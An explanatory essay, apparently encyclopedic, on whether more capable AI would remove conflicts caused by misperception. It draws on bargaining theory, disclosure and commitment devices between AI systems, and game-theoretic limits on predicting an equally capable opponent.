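# Whether more capable AI would end conflict caused by misperception

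## How mistaken beliefs can lead to costly conflict

In the study of conflict, misperception is a false belief about a counterpart's strength, intentions, beliefs or likely next actions. The counterpart can be a person, a company, a state or an AI system. Historians blame misperception for many wars, and legal scholars explain some lawsuits in nearly the same terms. Some researchers expect that AI systems that model their counterparts much better than people do would mostly stop making these mistakes, while others think some of the mistakes have causes that better reasoning would not remove.

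### The puzzle of costly war

Wars end with some division of whatever the two sides were fighting over. If they had agreed on that division beforehand, both would have kept what they lost in the fighting. This makes it hard to explain why people who know what they are doing go to war. The same problem applies to any costly conflict, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than some available settlement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies almost the same definition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

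In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that most of the usual explanations are incomplete. They give reasons why force might look attractive to a leader, but they do not explain why the two sides failed to find a bargain that both preferred to fighting. Even if each side expected to gain more than it lost, that does not explain the failure, because a settlement would still have avoided the losses.

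Fearon found two answers that hold up even for rational leaders. One is private information, what a party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and its counterpart does not, together with an incentive to misrepresent it. A state that wants better terms has reason to bluff, so its rival cannot simply ask how hard it would fight and believe the reply. The other answer is a commitment problem, where a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep it. A rising state might gladly promise to stay modest once it is strong, but nothing will hold it to the promise, and its declining neighbour may prefer to fight now. (Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, and thought this a weaker explanation, since states can usually add side payments or draw lots.)

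Only the first answer concerns mistaken beliefs. In Fearon's model of the declining neighbour, neither state has private information, and each understands the other's motives perfectly. The declining state attacks because it correctly foresees the terms it will have to accept later. Better judgement of the other state would not prevent that war.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and the winner takes everything, but each side suffers damage worth 10. Both care only about the average result. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will refuse any share below 50. B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so it will let A have as much as 70. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. These settlements form the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the total damage the war would do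 to the two sides.

Now suppose B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and will concede at most 40. A still wants at least 50. No deal is acceptable to both, so they go to war, even though both would do better with a split of 60 and 40.

The general condition takes one line of algebra. Write pA for A's estimate of the chance that A wins, pB for B's estimate of that same chance, V for the prize, and cA and cB for the two costs. A demands at least pA × V − cA, and B concedes at most pB × V + cB. The demand exceeds the concession whenever

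(pA − pB) × V > cA + cB.

Bargaining fails, in other words, when the gap between the two estimates, times the prize, is larger than the joint cost of war. In the example the left side is 30 and the right side is 20. With the prize and the costs fixed, other pairs of beliefs give other results:

| A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Result |
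|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 70 | Deal possible |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 50 | 40 | No deal |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 30 | 50 | Deal possible |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 50 | Deal only at exactly 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 40 | 80 | Deal possible |

The third row is surprising because both parties are wrong (the true figure is still 0.6), yet a deal is still possible. If they settle on 40, the mistake leaves A worse off than it could have expected to be after a war, but they avoid fighting. Peace depends on the gap between the two estimates, so accuracy helps only to the extent that it narrows that gap.

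Correcting only one side's mistaken belief can even make a deal impossible. In the fourth row, A has learned the truth and B has not, and the bargaining range has shrunk from 20 points to a single division. If the losses from war had been any smaller, A's better information would have removed the last possible deal, unless B drew the right conclusion from A's tougher position.

The stakes also affect how much the parties can disagree before bargaining fails. Here they can differ by up to 0.2. If the prize were worth 1,000 and the costs stayed the same, bargaining would fail if they differed by more than 0.02.

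The same condition applies to lawsuits. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains that economists and legal scholars in the early 1970s worked out when a case must go to trial. This happens when the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than the joint cost of trial (less the cost of settling) divided by the damages. No settlement is then acceptable to both sides. Klerman and Lee caution that even when the gap is small enough for an acceptable settlement to exist, the parties may fail to reach it, as in wars, because each still wants the bigger share.

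Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) shows how that wish for a bigger share can lead to war. In their model, using the numbers above, A is either strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. Only A knows which. B makes one offer, which A can accept or answer with war. An offer of 50 satisfies even a strong A and leaves B with 50 for certain. An offer of 20 satisfies only a weak A, so B gets 80 if A is weak and a war worth 30 to B if A is strong.

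Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A is strong. The low offer is then worth 55 on average, so B makes it, and war follows half the time. (B would play safe only if it thought the chance of a strong A was above 0.6.) If even odds is exactly the right estimate given everything B could know, then B has reasoned correctly and its calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is perfect, but it still fights half the time.

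B's choice was a miscalculation, meaning a choice that turns out badly because it rested on a misperception or on a gamble about something unknown. In this case B gambled, and a cleverer B would have done the same, since only information about A could have changed the choice.

### Ignorance of facts, of minds and of choices

The examples so far mostly concern a factual question, who would win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. The 1904 war between Russia and Japan fits this view. Russian leaders were almost certain their military could beat Japan's, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Together, the two estimates of victory add up to far more than 100 percent. As Fearon reads the historians, Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria largely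 because it believed Japan would not dare to attack.

Secret alliances can produce the same pattern. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes work by Bas and Schub, who used an index of national capability to calculate what each side in a dispute should have thought its chances were, given the allies it knew about. The two estimates sum to one unless there are secret allies, in which case the sum is higher. These calculations show that hidden allies would give both sides reason for optimism, but they don't show what leaders actually believed.

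A state may also not know what its counterpart wants, how much it would suffer to get it, or what it believes about everyone else. Two states can agree about who would win and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other cares. Fearon lists several wars that scholars have explained this way. North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend South Korea, and the United States then misjudged China's willingness to defend North Korea. Satellites can't observe this willingness the way they can count tanks.

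The two kinds of ignorance together make war more likely than one alone. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of mathematics lecture notes, works through a version of Fearon's model in which one nation seizes territory and the other decides whether to fight back. In that model, the average chance of war is about 0.21 when the first nation is unsure only of the other's costs, and about 0.34 when it is also unsure how the other rates its chances of victory. Both numbers come from treating every possible value as equally likely, so only the direction of the change should carry over to real crises.

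Conflict can also occur because neither side knows what the other will choose. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Each may know the other's car and preferences exactly and still have to guess what the other will do. Clifton uses this game to show how rational agents can collide if each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, so both drive on. The condition on the gap between estimates does not cover this case, because the drivers agree on every fact. Good outcomes are available, but neither driver correctly predicts a decision that the other may not have made yet.

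### Absolute and relative capability

"More capable AI" can refer to absolute or relative capability. Absolute capability is how well a system performs against a fixed standard, such as how often its forecasts come true. Relative capability is how well it performs against a particular counterpart, which may also be improving. If two rivals both replace their analysts with much better systems, both gain absolute capability, but their relative capability may not change.

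When a dispute is about facts, a rise in both sides' absolute capability seems likely to reduce conflict. In a well-known 1984 model of lawsuits by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, each side estimates the facts of the case with some random error. Klerman and Lee note that as these errors shrink towards zero, so does the rate of trials. The same disagreement about the facts can make the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by about 34 percentage points in a close case, but by only about 2 in a lopsided one. A small misreading probably also matters most between armies of nearly equal strength.

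A counterpart in a dispute can hide information, plant false evidence, or change its plans once it suspects that someone has guessed them, whereas the facts of a car accident don't change while lawyers study them. Relative capability therefore matters more in such a dispute, and one side's lead does not guarantee peace. In 1904, Japan had a far better intelligence service than Russia and a more accurate picture of the coming war. Their estimates continued to differ because Russia did not revise its own and Japan could not correct it. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

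### Two views of what capable AI would change

Optimists start from how badly people reason about their rivals. If leaders disagreed about relative strength mainly because each held secrets, a rational leader who saw an opponent stand firm should have concluded that the opponent was stronger than expected. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of a leader doing so in any international crisis. He took this as a sign that bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work through very complex problems, might matter more than secrets about military capability. Better AI ought to reduce this limitation.

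AI systems might also be able to reassure others in ways that people can't. Clifton suggests that they could let a counterpart inspect copies of them. This would be a form of verifiable disclosure, which means revealing private information in a way that the counterpart can check. The researcher Allan Dafoe coined the name "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the strong version of this optimistic view, which holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another.

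Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* sets out the opposing claim, labelled "Capabilities aren't Sufficient", that a system capable enough to get into a costly conflict may not be capable enough to avoid it. One reason Clifton gives is that the ability to start a destructive fight could arrive well before the ability to inspect an opponent's inner workings. Another is that making oneself transparent takes time and effort, which a system in a tight race may not be able to spare. A third is that a very complex party's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise, so a counterpart could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations.

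More information can also backfire. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that there are games in which adding an informed AI leaves a defender worse off on average. In one, the AI knows whether the defender is strong and can announce it. Once the attacker expects such announcements, it takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack. The proof does not show how common such games are.

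The two views are closer than they sound. A sceptic can grant that AI will judge rivals better than people do on average, and an optimist does not need the error rate to reach zero. They differ over how much of the gap between estimates comes from poor reasoning, and over whether the other causes shrink or grow as both sides improve. The candidate sources of error are these:

- Weak reasoning: a party has the evidence it needs and draws the wrong conclusion.
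- Hidden information: only the counterpart knows the deciding fact, and it has reasons to keep things that way.
- Equal opponents: the counterpart models its rival just as well as the rival models it, and can act to defeat a prediction.
- Missing common knowledge: both parties know a fact, but they do not both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.
- Hostile inputs: someone feeds a system data designed to mislead it.
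- Novelty: nothing in the record resembles the weapon or the situation at hand.
- Shared errors: two systems built from the same data or the same parent model go wrong on the same cases.
- Speed: decisions follow one another so quickly that nobody catches a mistake before the next decision rests on it.

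## The argument that ideally rational agents would never fight by mistake

A stronger form of the optimistic view concerns perfectly rational agents, not just capable ones. Participants on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, argued over it in June 2017. One said that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because each could fake its source code and neither could trust the other. Another answered that sufficiently rational agents "will never go to war".

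### The argument step by step

The optimist's argument has four steps. It uses the numbers from the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, in which A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would suffer damage worth 10.

1. War wastes resources. If A and B fight, they end up with 80 between them instead of 100.
2. Informed rational agents agree about how a war would probably go. If they disagreed, at least one of them would hold a mistaken belief that was hurting it.
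3. They can divide the prize in proportion to their chances, 60 to A and 40 to B. War would give them 50 and 30 on average, so each side gains exactly what fighting would have cost it.
4. Both can work this out, so they take the deal.

Step 3 works whatever the balance of power, with the stronger side getting more. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a country that has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour. The two sides don't have to like each other or want similar things. Nobody has to enforce the split either, as long as their relative strength stays the same, because if A attacked after receiving its 60, it would swap 60 for a gamble worth 50.

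The optimist also proposed that agents who still want to fight could commit in advance to accept the result of some other procedure that predicts the outcome, such as a simulated war or a real one confined to 1 percent of the universe. This can work even when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 100, and a real war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, while B puts A's chance at 0.3. A then expects 50 from a real war and B expects 60, so no fixed division of the prize satisfies both. If both trust the simulation, A expects 60 from it and B expects 70, so both prefer it to a real war.

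The result of the simulation is hard to enforce because the loser gets nothing and can still start a real war, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Clifton makes the same objection to settling a dispute over a holy site by lottery. The optimist thought that rational agents would find a way to bind themselves, for instance by merging. Two AIs would bargain over the design of a joint successor, build it in a place both could watch, hand over their resources gradually and then shut down.

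The optimist also used a demanding definition of rationality, one that included the ability to commit in advance and excluded any way of reasoning that predictably leaves an agent worse off than it could be. The conclusion follows almost automatically from that definition, but it is still an open question whether a very capable AI would be rational in this sense.

A third participant, who had read Fearon, accepted that commitment problems might disappear but did not believe that private information would, because rivals would still have reason to bluff. This critic suspected that agents who knew too little about each other to bargain safely might also refuse to exchange information first, and suggested testing this in a small game that randomly sets how much a war would harm one party and reveals the result only to that party.

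### What Aumann's theorem adds

A well-known theorem supports step 2. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, and then learn different things. He proved that if their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

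The proof starts with the set of all situations consistent with what A and B commonly know. A's estimate is the same everywhere in that set, whatever A has privately seen. If that estimate is 0.6, the event's average probability over the set is also 0.6. The same reasoning applies to B's estimate. Since A and B began with the same prior, the event has only one probability over that set, so their estimates must match.

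The theorem does not require both sides to have the same information, though one LessWrong participant objected that it does. Two sides can therefore agree without having pooled what they know. If A sees one coin toss and B sees another, each puts the chance that the coins match at one half. Telling each other their estimates doesn't change them, although between them they know the answer. This is less of a problem for bargaining, because two sides that agree on the wrong odds can still find a deal.

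The theorem requires a common prior, but AI systems from different developers may weigh the same evidence differently. The optimist argued that a disagreement about facts can be treated as a difference in goals, which the parties can trade over. For example, an agent that puts the chance of heads at 90 percent makes the same choices as one that puts it at 50 percent but cares nine times as much about what happens after heads as after tails. Another participant pointed out that this only works if the parties know each other's goals.

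The theorem also assumes that each side's real estimate is common knowledge. In a dispute it usually isn't, because each side has an incentive to bluff. The theorem doesn't provide a way for rivals to learn each other's real estimates.

### Correct beliefs can still lead to war

Suppose, as before, that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and its cost of war is 10. Both sides agree on A's chance, but this time only B knows its own cost, which is 30 if B is weak and 5 if B is tough. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

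A weak B expects 40 − 30 = 10 from war, so it will let A have as much as 90. A tough B expects 40 − 5 = 35 and will let A have at most 65. If A demands 65, both types accept. If A demands 90, only a weak B accepts, and a tough one starts a war that is worth 50 to A. Write q for the chance that B is tough. Demanding 90 gives A an average of

90 × (1 − q) + 50 × q = 90 − 40q,

which is more than 65 whenever q is below 0.625.

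If q is 0.3, A gets 78 on average by demanding 90, so it makes that demand, and war follows 30 percent of the time. As in Slantchev and Tarar's model, the party making the demand is perfectly calibrated and still risks war. Step 2 of the optimist's argument holds in full, since nobody disagrees about the likely outcome of a war. But step 4 fails, because A would reject both the proportional split and a binding simulated war, either of which would give it only 60. This supports the critic's hunch, at least for a party that can issue a final demand.

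Judging B more accurately helps less than one might expect. The table shows what happens when A gets a clue about B's type.

| What A can tell about B | A's estimate that B is tough | A demands | How often war comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 90 | 30% |
| A faint clue | 0.1 or 0.5, equally often | 90 in both cases | 30% |
| Nothing | 0.65 | 65 | Never |
| A stronger clue | 0.4 or 0.9, equally often | 90 or 65 | 20% |
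| B's exact type | 0 or 1 | 90 or 65 | Never |

In the second row, A knows more than in the first but behaves the same, because neither of its estimates reaches 0.625. In the fourth row, A would play safe if it knew only the 0.65 average, but with better information it gambles whenever B looks weak, and is sometimes wrong. This raises A's average from 65 to 69.5 but causes wars where there were none. Only complete knowledge of B's type reliably prevents war.

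The result depends on A's power to make a final demand. If some outside rule imposed the 60–40 split, both types of B would accept it, but there isn't always such a rule. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a classic theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that in some settings no bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient deal if the parties can lie about their private information. The paper also cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which a negotiating agent that learned by trial and error failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model that imitated human negotiators. That system was primitive by current standards, so it is weak evidence about capable AI, but an agent that bargains harder can be expected to fail in this way.

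### Proving what one knows

A tough B could try to avoid the war by proving that it is tough, and AI systems might be better than people at this kind of verifiable disclosure.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that the possibility of such proof is enough, which economists call unraveling. Suppose B has one of three levels of strength, and that proving its level would earn it a share of 40, 30 or 20. If B stays silent, A gives it the average for the types that might be silent, which is 30 at first. The strongest type can get 40 by proving its strength, so it does. Silence now earns only 25, so the middle type proves its strength too. Only the weakest type stays silent, and A can infer its level from that. A therefore learns B's strength in every case, even though B never had to disclose it.

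The argument fails in several known cases, two of which DiGiovanni and Clifton list from the economics literature. First, A may not know whether B is able to prove its strength, so B could be strong even if it stays silent. Second, disclosure may be costly, so some types of B won't disclose. Better technology should reduce both problems.

Proving its cost would not help the tough B in the example above. If B proves that its cost is only 5, A demands 65, which leaves B with 35, the same as it would get from war. B gains nothing from the proof, and if proving has any cost, B will stay silent and fight. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses relationships in which the side that learns the secret uses it to take everything above what the other could get by walking away. In some equilibria (sets of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone), the party with the secret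 even ends up worse off than if it could not prove anything.

Proof can also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country whose army is strong but has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't risk a sneak attack without knowing which place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors assessing the army would also find the weak point. The strong country therefore keeps them out, and if the rival thinks the army is probably weak, the two countries go to war. Clifton adds that unraveling would work again if the country could show only its strength, but that limiting what an inspection reveals may be hard. This seems especially hard for an AI system that proves its resolve by sharing its code.

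A party may disclose only the evidence that favors it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one test, can run more in private, and then chooses which extra results to show. If the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender could run, and the sender could gain by picking among them, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the public test. More capable systems can probably run more private tests on themselves, which would give a counterpart more reason to doubt what they disclose.

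### Disclosure with conditions attached

A tough B needs a promise from A before it will prove that it is tough. Suppose A commits to demand only 60 from any B that provides this proof, and 90 from any other B. A tough B now gets 40 instead of 35, so it discloses. A's average rises from 78 to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81, and the wars stop. The promise has to be binding, because once A has seen the proof it would rather demand 65.

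DiGiovanni and Clifton worked out the general theory of such arrangements. In their model, each party hands its decisions to a device that can respond to the other party's device. The device reveals its owner's secrets and keeps to an agreed deal if the counterpart's device does the same. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the counterpart. They proved that any achievable outcome can then be an equilibrium, provided each party gets at least what it could secure while being punished. This includes outcomes where nothing is wasted, even where unconditional disclosure fails. The country with the weak point could admit inspectors whose government had bound itself not to attack it.

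They also showed how computer programs could serve as these devices. In the simplest earlier scheme, a program cooperates only if its counterpart's code is identical to its own, so a single changed character prevents cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton built on a less strict design by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, in which each program simulates the other and cooperates if the other would. Each program also has a small chance of cooperating outright, which keeps the two from simulating each other forever but makes them slightly exploitable. If that chance is 1 percent, then by their formula a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

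The optimist on LessWrong had informally sketched the same bargain, in which B commits to giving A a bigger share if it can verify A's hidden advantage, and A then lets B check. Others replied that merely mentioning a hidden advantage reveals information. B might also have to expose its own code, including any secrets in it, to show that its commitment was real.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a way around this second problem. Each AI places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. They can report only what both sides' devices permit, and if a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. Both sides have to trust the box, but they don't need a mediator.

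Each party also has to trust that the code it inspects is the code that governs the other's behaviour, and DiGiovanni and Clifton count the difficulty of showing this as an obstacle. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a party may not be able to inspect all of the code, and that the owner may change it afterwards. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring parties to reveal their source code may be unrealistic and may leave them with incompatible ways of making commitments. In a neural network, a commitment may be spread across millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. In 2023 they wrote that no human institution or AI system had the transparency their model assumes.

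### Which steps capability would supply

Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni tried to list every way that rational agents could end up in a costly conflict. "Rational" here means maximising expected utility, the average value of the results an agent foresees. This definition doesn't include the optimist's ability to commit.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that a party can't or won't disclose | A gambles that B is weak |
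| No way to commit to a peaceful deal | A declining state attacks a rising one |
| An indivisible prize and no way to settle it by lot | Two states claim the same holy site |
| A bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Two hunters each chase a hare, though they could catch a stag together |
| Miscoordination | Both drivers in Chicken drive on |
| Fear of being punished for cooperating | An agent refuses every deal because it thinks its counterpart attacks those who offer one |

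They argue informally that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. If agents have no secrets, can make conditional commitments and can settle disputes by a shared lottery, then some equilibrium gives an efficient outcome that each agent prefers to acting alone. A conflict that is unavoidable in equilibrium must therefore come from one of the first three causes. The last three causes apply when a good equilibrium exists but the agents miss it. The authors think two of these, the bad equilibrium and the fear of punishment, are unlikely.

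The optimist's first step depends on what the agents want, and greater capability won't ensure that they want the right things. A spiteful agent counts its counterpart's losses as partly a gain, so war is less bad for it and it prefers fewer settlements to fighting. Clifton notes that training could produce such agents if it selects those that do best relative to their opponents, since hurting an opponent then helps an agent as much as improving its own results.

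Greater capability helps most with step 2. Two excellent forecasters with the same evidence about a war should give similar odds. If the deciding fact is hidden, one side must disclose it or the other must infer it from outside, and there may be limits to how well an agent can predict another of equal ability.

Step 3, at least when it needs a binding deal, depends on tools for commitment and disclosure, which highly capable AIs might well build. Two of Clifton's three reasons for doubt concern timing: destructive power may arrive before these tools, and races may leave no time for transparency. Both apply mainly to the early period when several AI systems are approaching or passing human level. The third, the difficulty of summarising a very complex party's willingness to fight, could last indefinitely, because the AIs being inspected grow more complex as the inspectors grow more capable.

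Capability can work against step 4. In the two-type example, war comes because A calculates correctly that a gamble is worth taking. A less able A might have settled for a fair-looking split. Conditional disclosure would change A's calculation, but only once both sides have the tools for it. Even then, the theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and the parties may not find it. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni sets private information aside, expecting it to make little difference to which remedies are most promising, and drops the assumption that agents have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments. The paper's concern is closer to miscoordination, where both sides may bind themselves to incompatible demands.

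Partial progress on commitment could also make matters worse. Clifton warns that if threats become somewhat more credible, agents may make them more often and carry more of them out. The cited support is unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose A demands 20 from B and threatens to do damage if B refuses. If A carries out the threat, A loses 10, while half of all Bs would lose 100 and the other half 30. B gives in if its loss, times the chance that A follows through, is more than 20.

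If that chance is 0.1, nobody pays and A has no reason to make threats. If it is 0.5, the vulnerable Bs pay and the others refuse. A gains 7.5 on average, so it threatens everyone and carries out the threat in a quarter of all cases. If the chance is 0.9, everyone pays and A never has to carry out the threat. An AI that gradually got better at binding itself could spend some time in the middle of that range.

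## Limits on predicting a counterpart of equal ability

A party can try to predict what its counterpart will do even if the counterpart discloses nothing. More capable AI should be better at this and should do well against weaker opponents, but much of its advantage can disappear against an opponent that has improved by the same amount.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails and reveal their choices at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the pennies match and loses a dollar to B if they differ. The better predictor wins money on average. For example, if A guesses B's choice correctly 60 percent of the time, A gains an average of 20 cents a round.

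Suppose neither player chooses at random. Each predicts the other's choice and plays the side that would win if the prediction were right. When A predicts correctly, the pennies match, so B predicted wrongly. When A predicts wrongly, the pennies differ, so B was right. Exactly one of them is right in each round, so their success rates add up to 100 percent no matter how capable they are. Two equally good players are therefore each right half the time, the same rate they would get by guessing.

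Even a less capable B can hold A to even odds by tossing its penny and playing whichever side comes up, provided A can't foresee the toss. This is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. If both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy, and this is the game's only equilibrium. Each player then knows the exact probability that the other will play heads (50 percent) but can't use it to improve its own odds.

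### Doing the opposite of the forecast

A player can also defeat a prediction without randomizing. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) gives a way to defeat any forecasting rule. If the rule gives a probability of one half or less that the opponent will choose Left next, the opponent chooses Left; otherwise, the opponent chooses Right. The forecast is then off by at least 0.5 every time, so no rule can learn to predict every possible opponent. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

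The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar argument about people. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, describe his "avoider", who repeats the predictor's calculation and then does something other than what it predicts. Scriven's argument also covers what Lewis and Richardson call "a suitable robot", which needs no free will or randomness to defy the prediction. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) argues that determinism alone does not stop a machine from defying predictions about itself.

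The argument holds only if the avoider can see the forecast or reproduce it. It may not apply to a predictor that uses secret data or a secret method, or one whose calculation is too long for the avoider to repeat. The argument is therefore strongest between equals, because each can follow the other's reasoning.

### The cost of simulating an equal

Suppose A tries to predict B by running a complete copy of B's reasoning. If there is no shortcut, A needs at least as much computation as B uses, plus a little more to act on the result. If B predicts A in the same way, B needs more computation than A. They cannot each use more than the other, so they cannot both succeed. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes how, if both try, A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end.

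A player with ten times its opponent's computing power may be able to finish simulating that opponent. If both players' computing power increases tenfold, neither gains this advantage.

Full simulation is often unnecessary, though. A chess player can predict that an opponent will recapture a queen without simulating the opponent's brain. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that a neural network trained on records of agents predicting each other also avoids the regress, because it returns a forecast without running the agents. The forecast may be wrong, and reasoning a few levels deeper can improve it.

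Shortcuts like these work best when the counterpart has no reason to be hard to predict. In matching pennies, B gains by finding whatever A's shortcut leaves out. Many disputes are less hostile than matching pennies, so the simulation argument limits what a predictor can guarantee more than what it will usually achieve.

### Learning from repeated play

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who meet many times can learn to predict each other from experience. In their setting, the same game repeats forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and begins with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using. It updates these beliefs using Bayes' rule and plays the best response to them. If each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use, everyone learns to predict everyone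 else, and play comes close to an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on initial beliefs a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet, although it sounds mild. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives an example based on matching pennies with slightly uneven prizes. Each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, and considers every bias possible. After each round, each player updates its estimate and almost always finds one side a little better, so it plays that side with certainty. Neither player has allowed for the possibility that the other is choosing this way instead of tossing a coin.

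Widening the players' beliefs is not enough to fix this, because once B takes A's real strategy into account, B's best strategy changes. A then has to allow for B's new strategy, which changes A's best strategy, and so on. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Finding a large set with this property is known as the grain of truth problem.

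*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that contains the best response to any mixture of its members. The strategies are for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If tit for tat (copying the opponent's last move) is added to the set, the best response is a more elaborate strategy outside it.

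Nachbar's published version (1997) shows that this trouble is common. Suppose the players regard a set of strategies as ordinary, for example all those a program of limited length could carry out. Nachbar requires the set to be neutral, which means roughly that it is symmetric across players and actions, includes trivial variations of its members, and has a deterministic strategy for each random one. In many games, no beliefs allow both players to learn to predict every ordinary strategy and also have an ordinary best response. This holds for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are.

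In the proof for matching pennies, A plays a deterministic ordinary strategy, which some ordinary strategy of B's beats in every round. If A could learn to predict B's strategy, A would do better by switching to one that exploits the prediction, so A's original strategy was not the best response. The best response has to use everything A can predict, which makes it more complicated than any ordinary strategy, and B was not expecting it. This suggests that improvements in prediction could partly cancel out, because an agent that uses its predictions well becomes harder to predict.

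Nachbar adds that the theorem shows only that nobody can rule out a failure of prediction on these assumptions, not that failure is certain or even likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only have to learn to predict optimal play, and that this is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games. In coordination games, players want their choices to fit together, so they gain less from surprising each other.

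### When no learning rule works

Foster and Young's theorem makes no assumption about how the players learn. It concerns two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the available actions, as in matching pennies. Each payoff changes by a small random amount before play begins. Both players know the distribution of these changes, but each sees only the changes to its own payoffs. The players optimise perfectly, value later rounds less than earlier ones, and learn only from the moves they observe. If the changes are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

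Their explanation uses a game in which the prizes are ice cream, milkshakes, cokes and chips, and neither player knows the other's tastes. As in ordinary matching pennies, both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, B's tastes would have to make the two sides equally valuable at exactly that probability. Those tastes could take any value within a range, but B could have reached only a limited number of predictions by that round, so the chance of an exact balance is zero. B therefore plays one side for certain, and so does A, which means they can't both predict well. This simple version applies to players who ignore the future, and most of the proof extends it to players who take the future into account.

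Foster and Young point out that if each player in matching pennies assumes the other will keep playing heads and tails at its past frequencies, their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium. Someone who looked only at the totals might think the players understood each other, even though they kept mispredicting each other's next move.

The theorem assumes that players optimise perfectly. A player willing to randomise between two options of nearly equal value would lose very little and might be much easier to predict. Foster and Young also prove a weaker result for every finite game, but it shows only that learning fails with some positive probability, which could be tiny. The theorem does not apply if the players have evidence besides past moves, such as each other's code.

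### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth problem has a solution, at least for idealised agents. It relies on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether another program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than, say, 0.5. The other program may also query the oracle, and a program may query it about itself.

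The diagonal argument does not produce a contradiction here, because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the number in the question. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is false.

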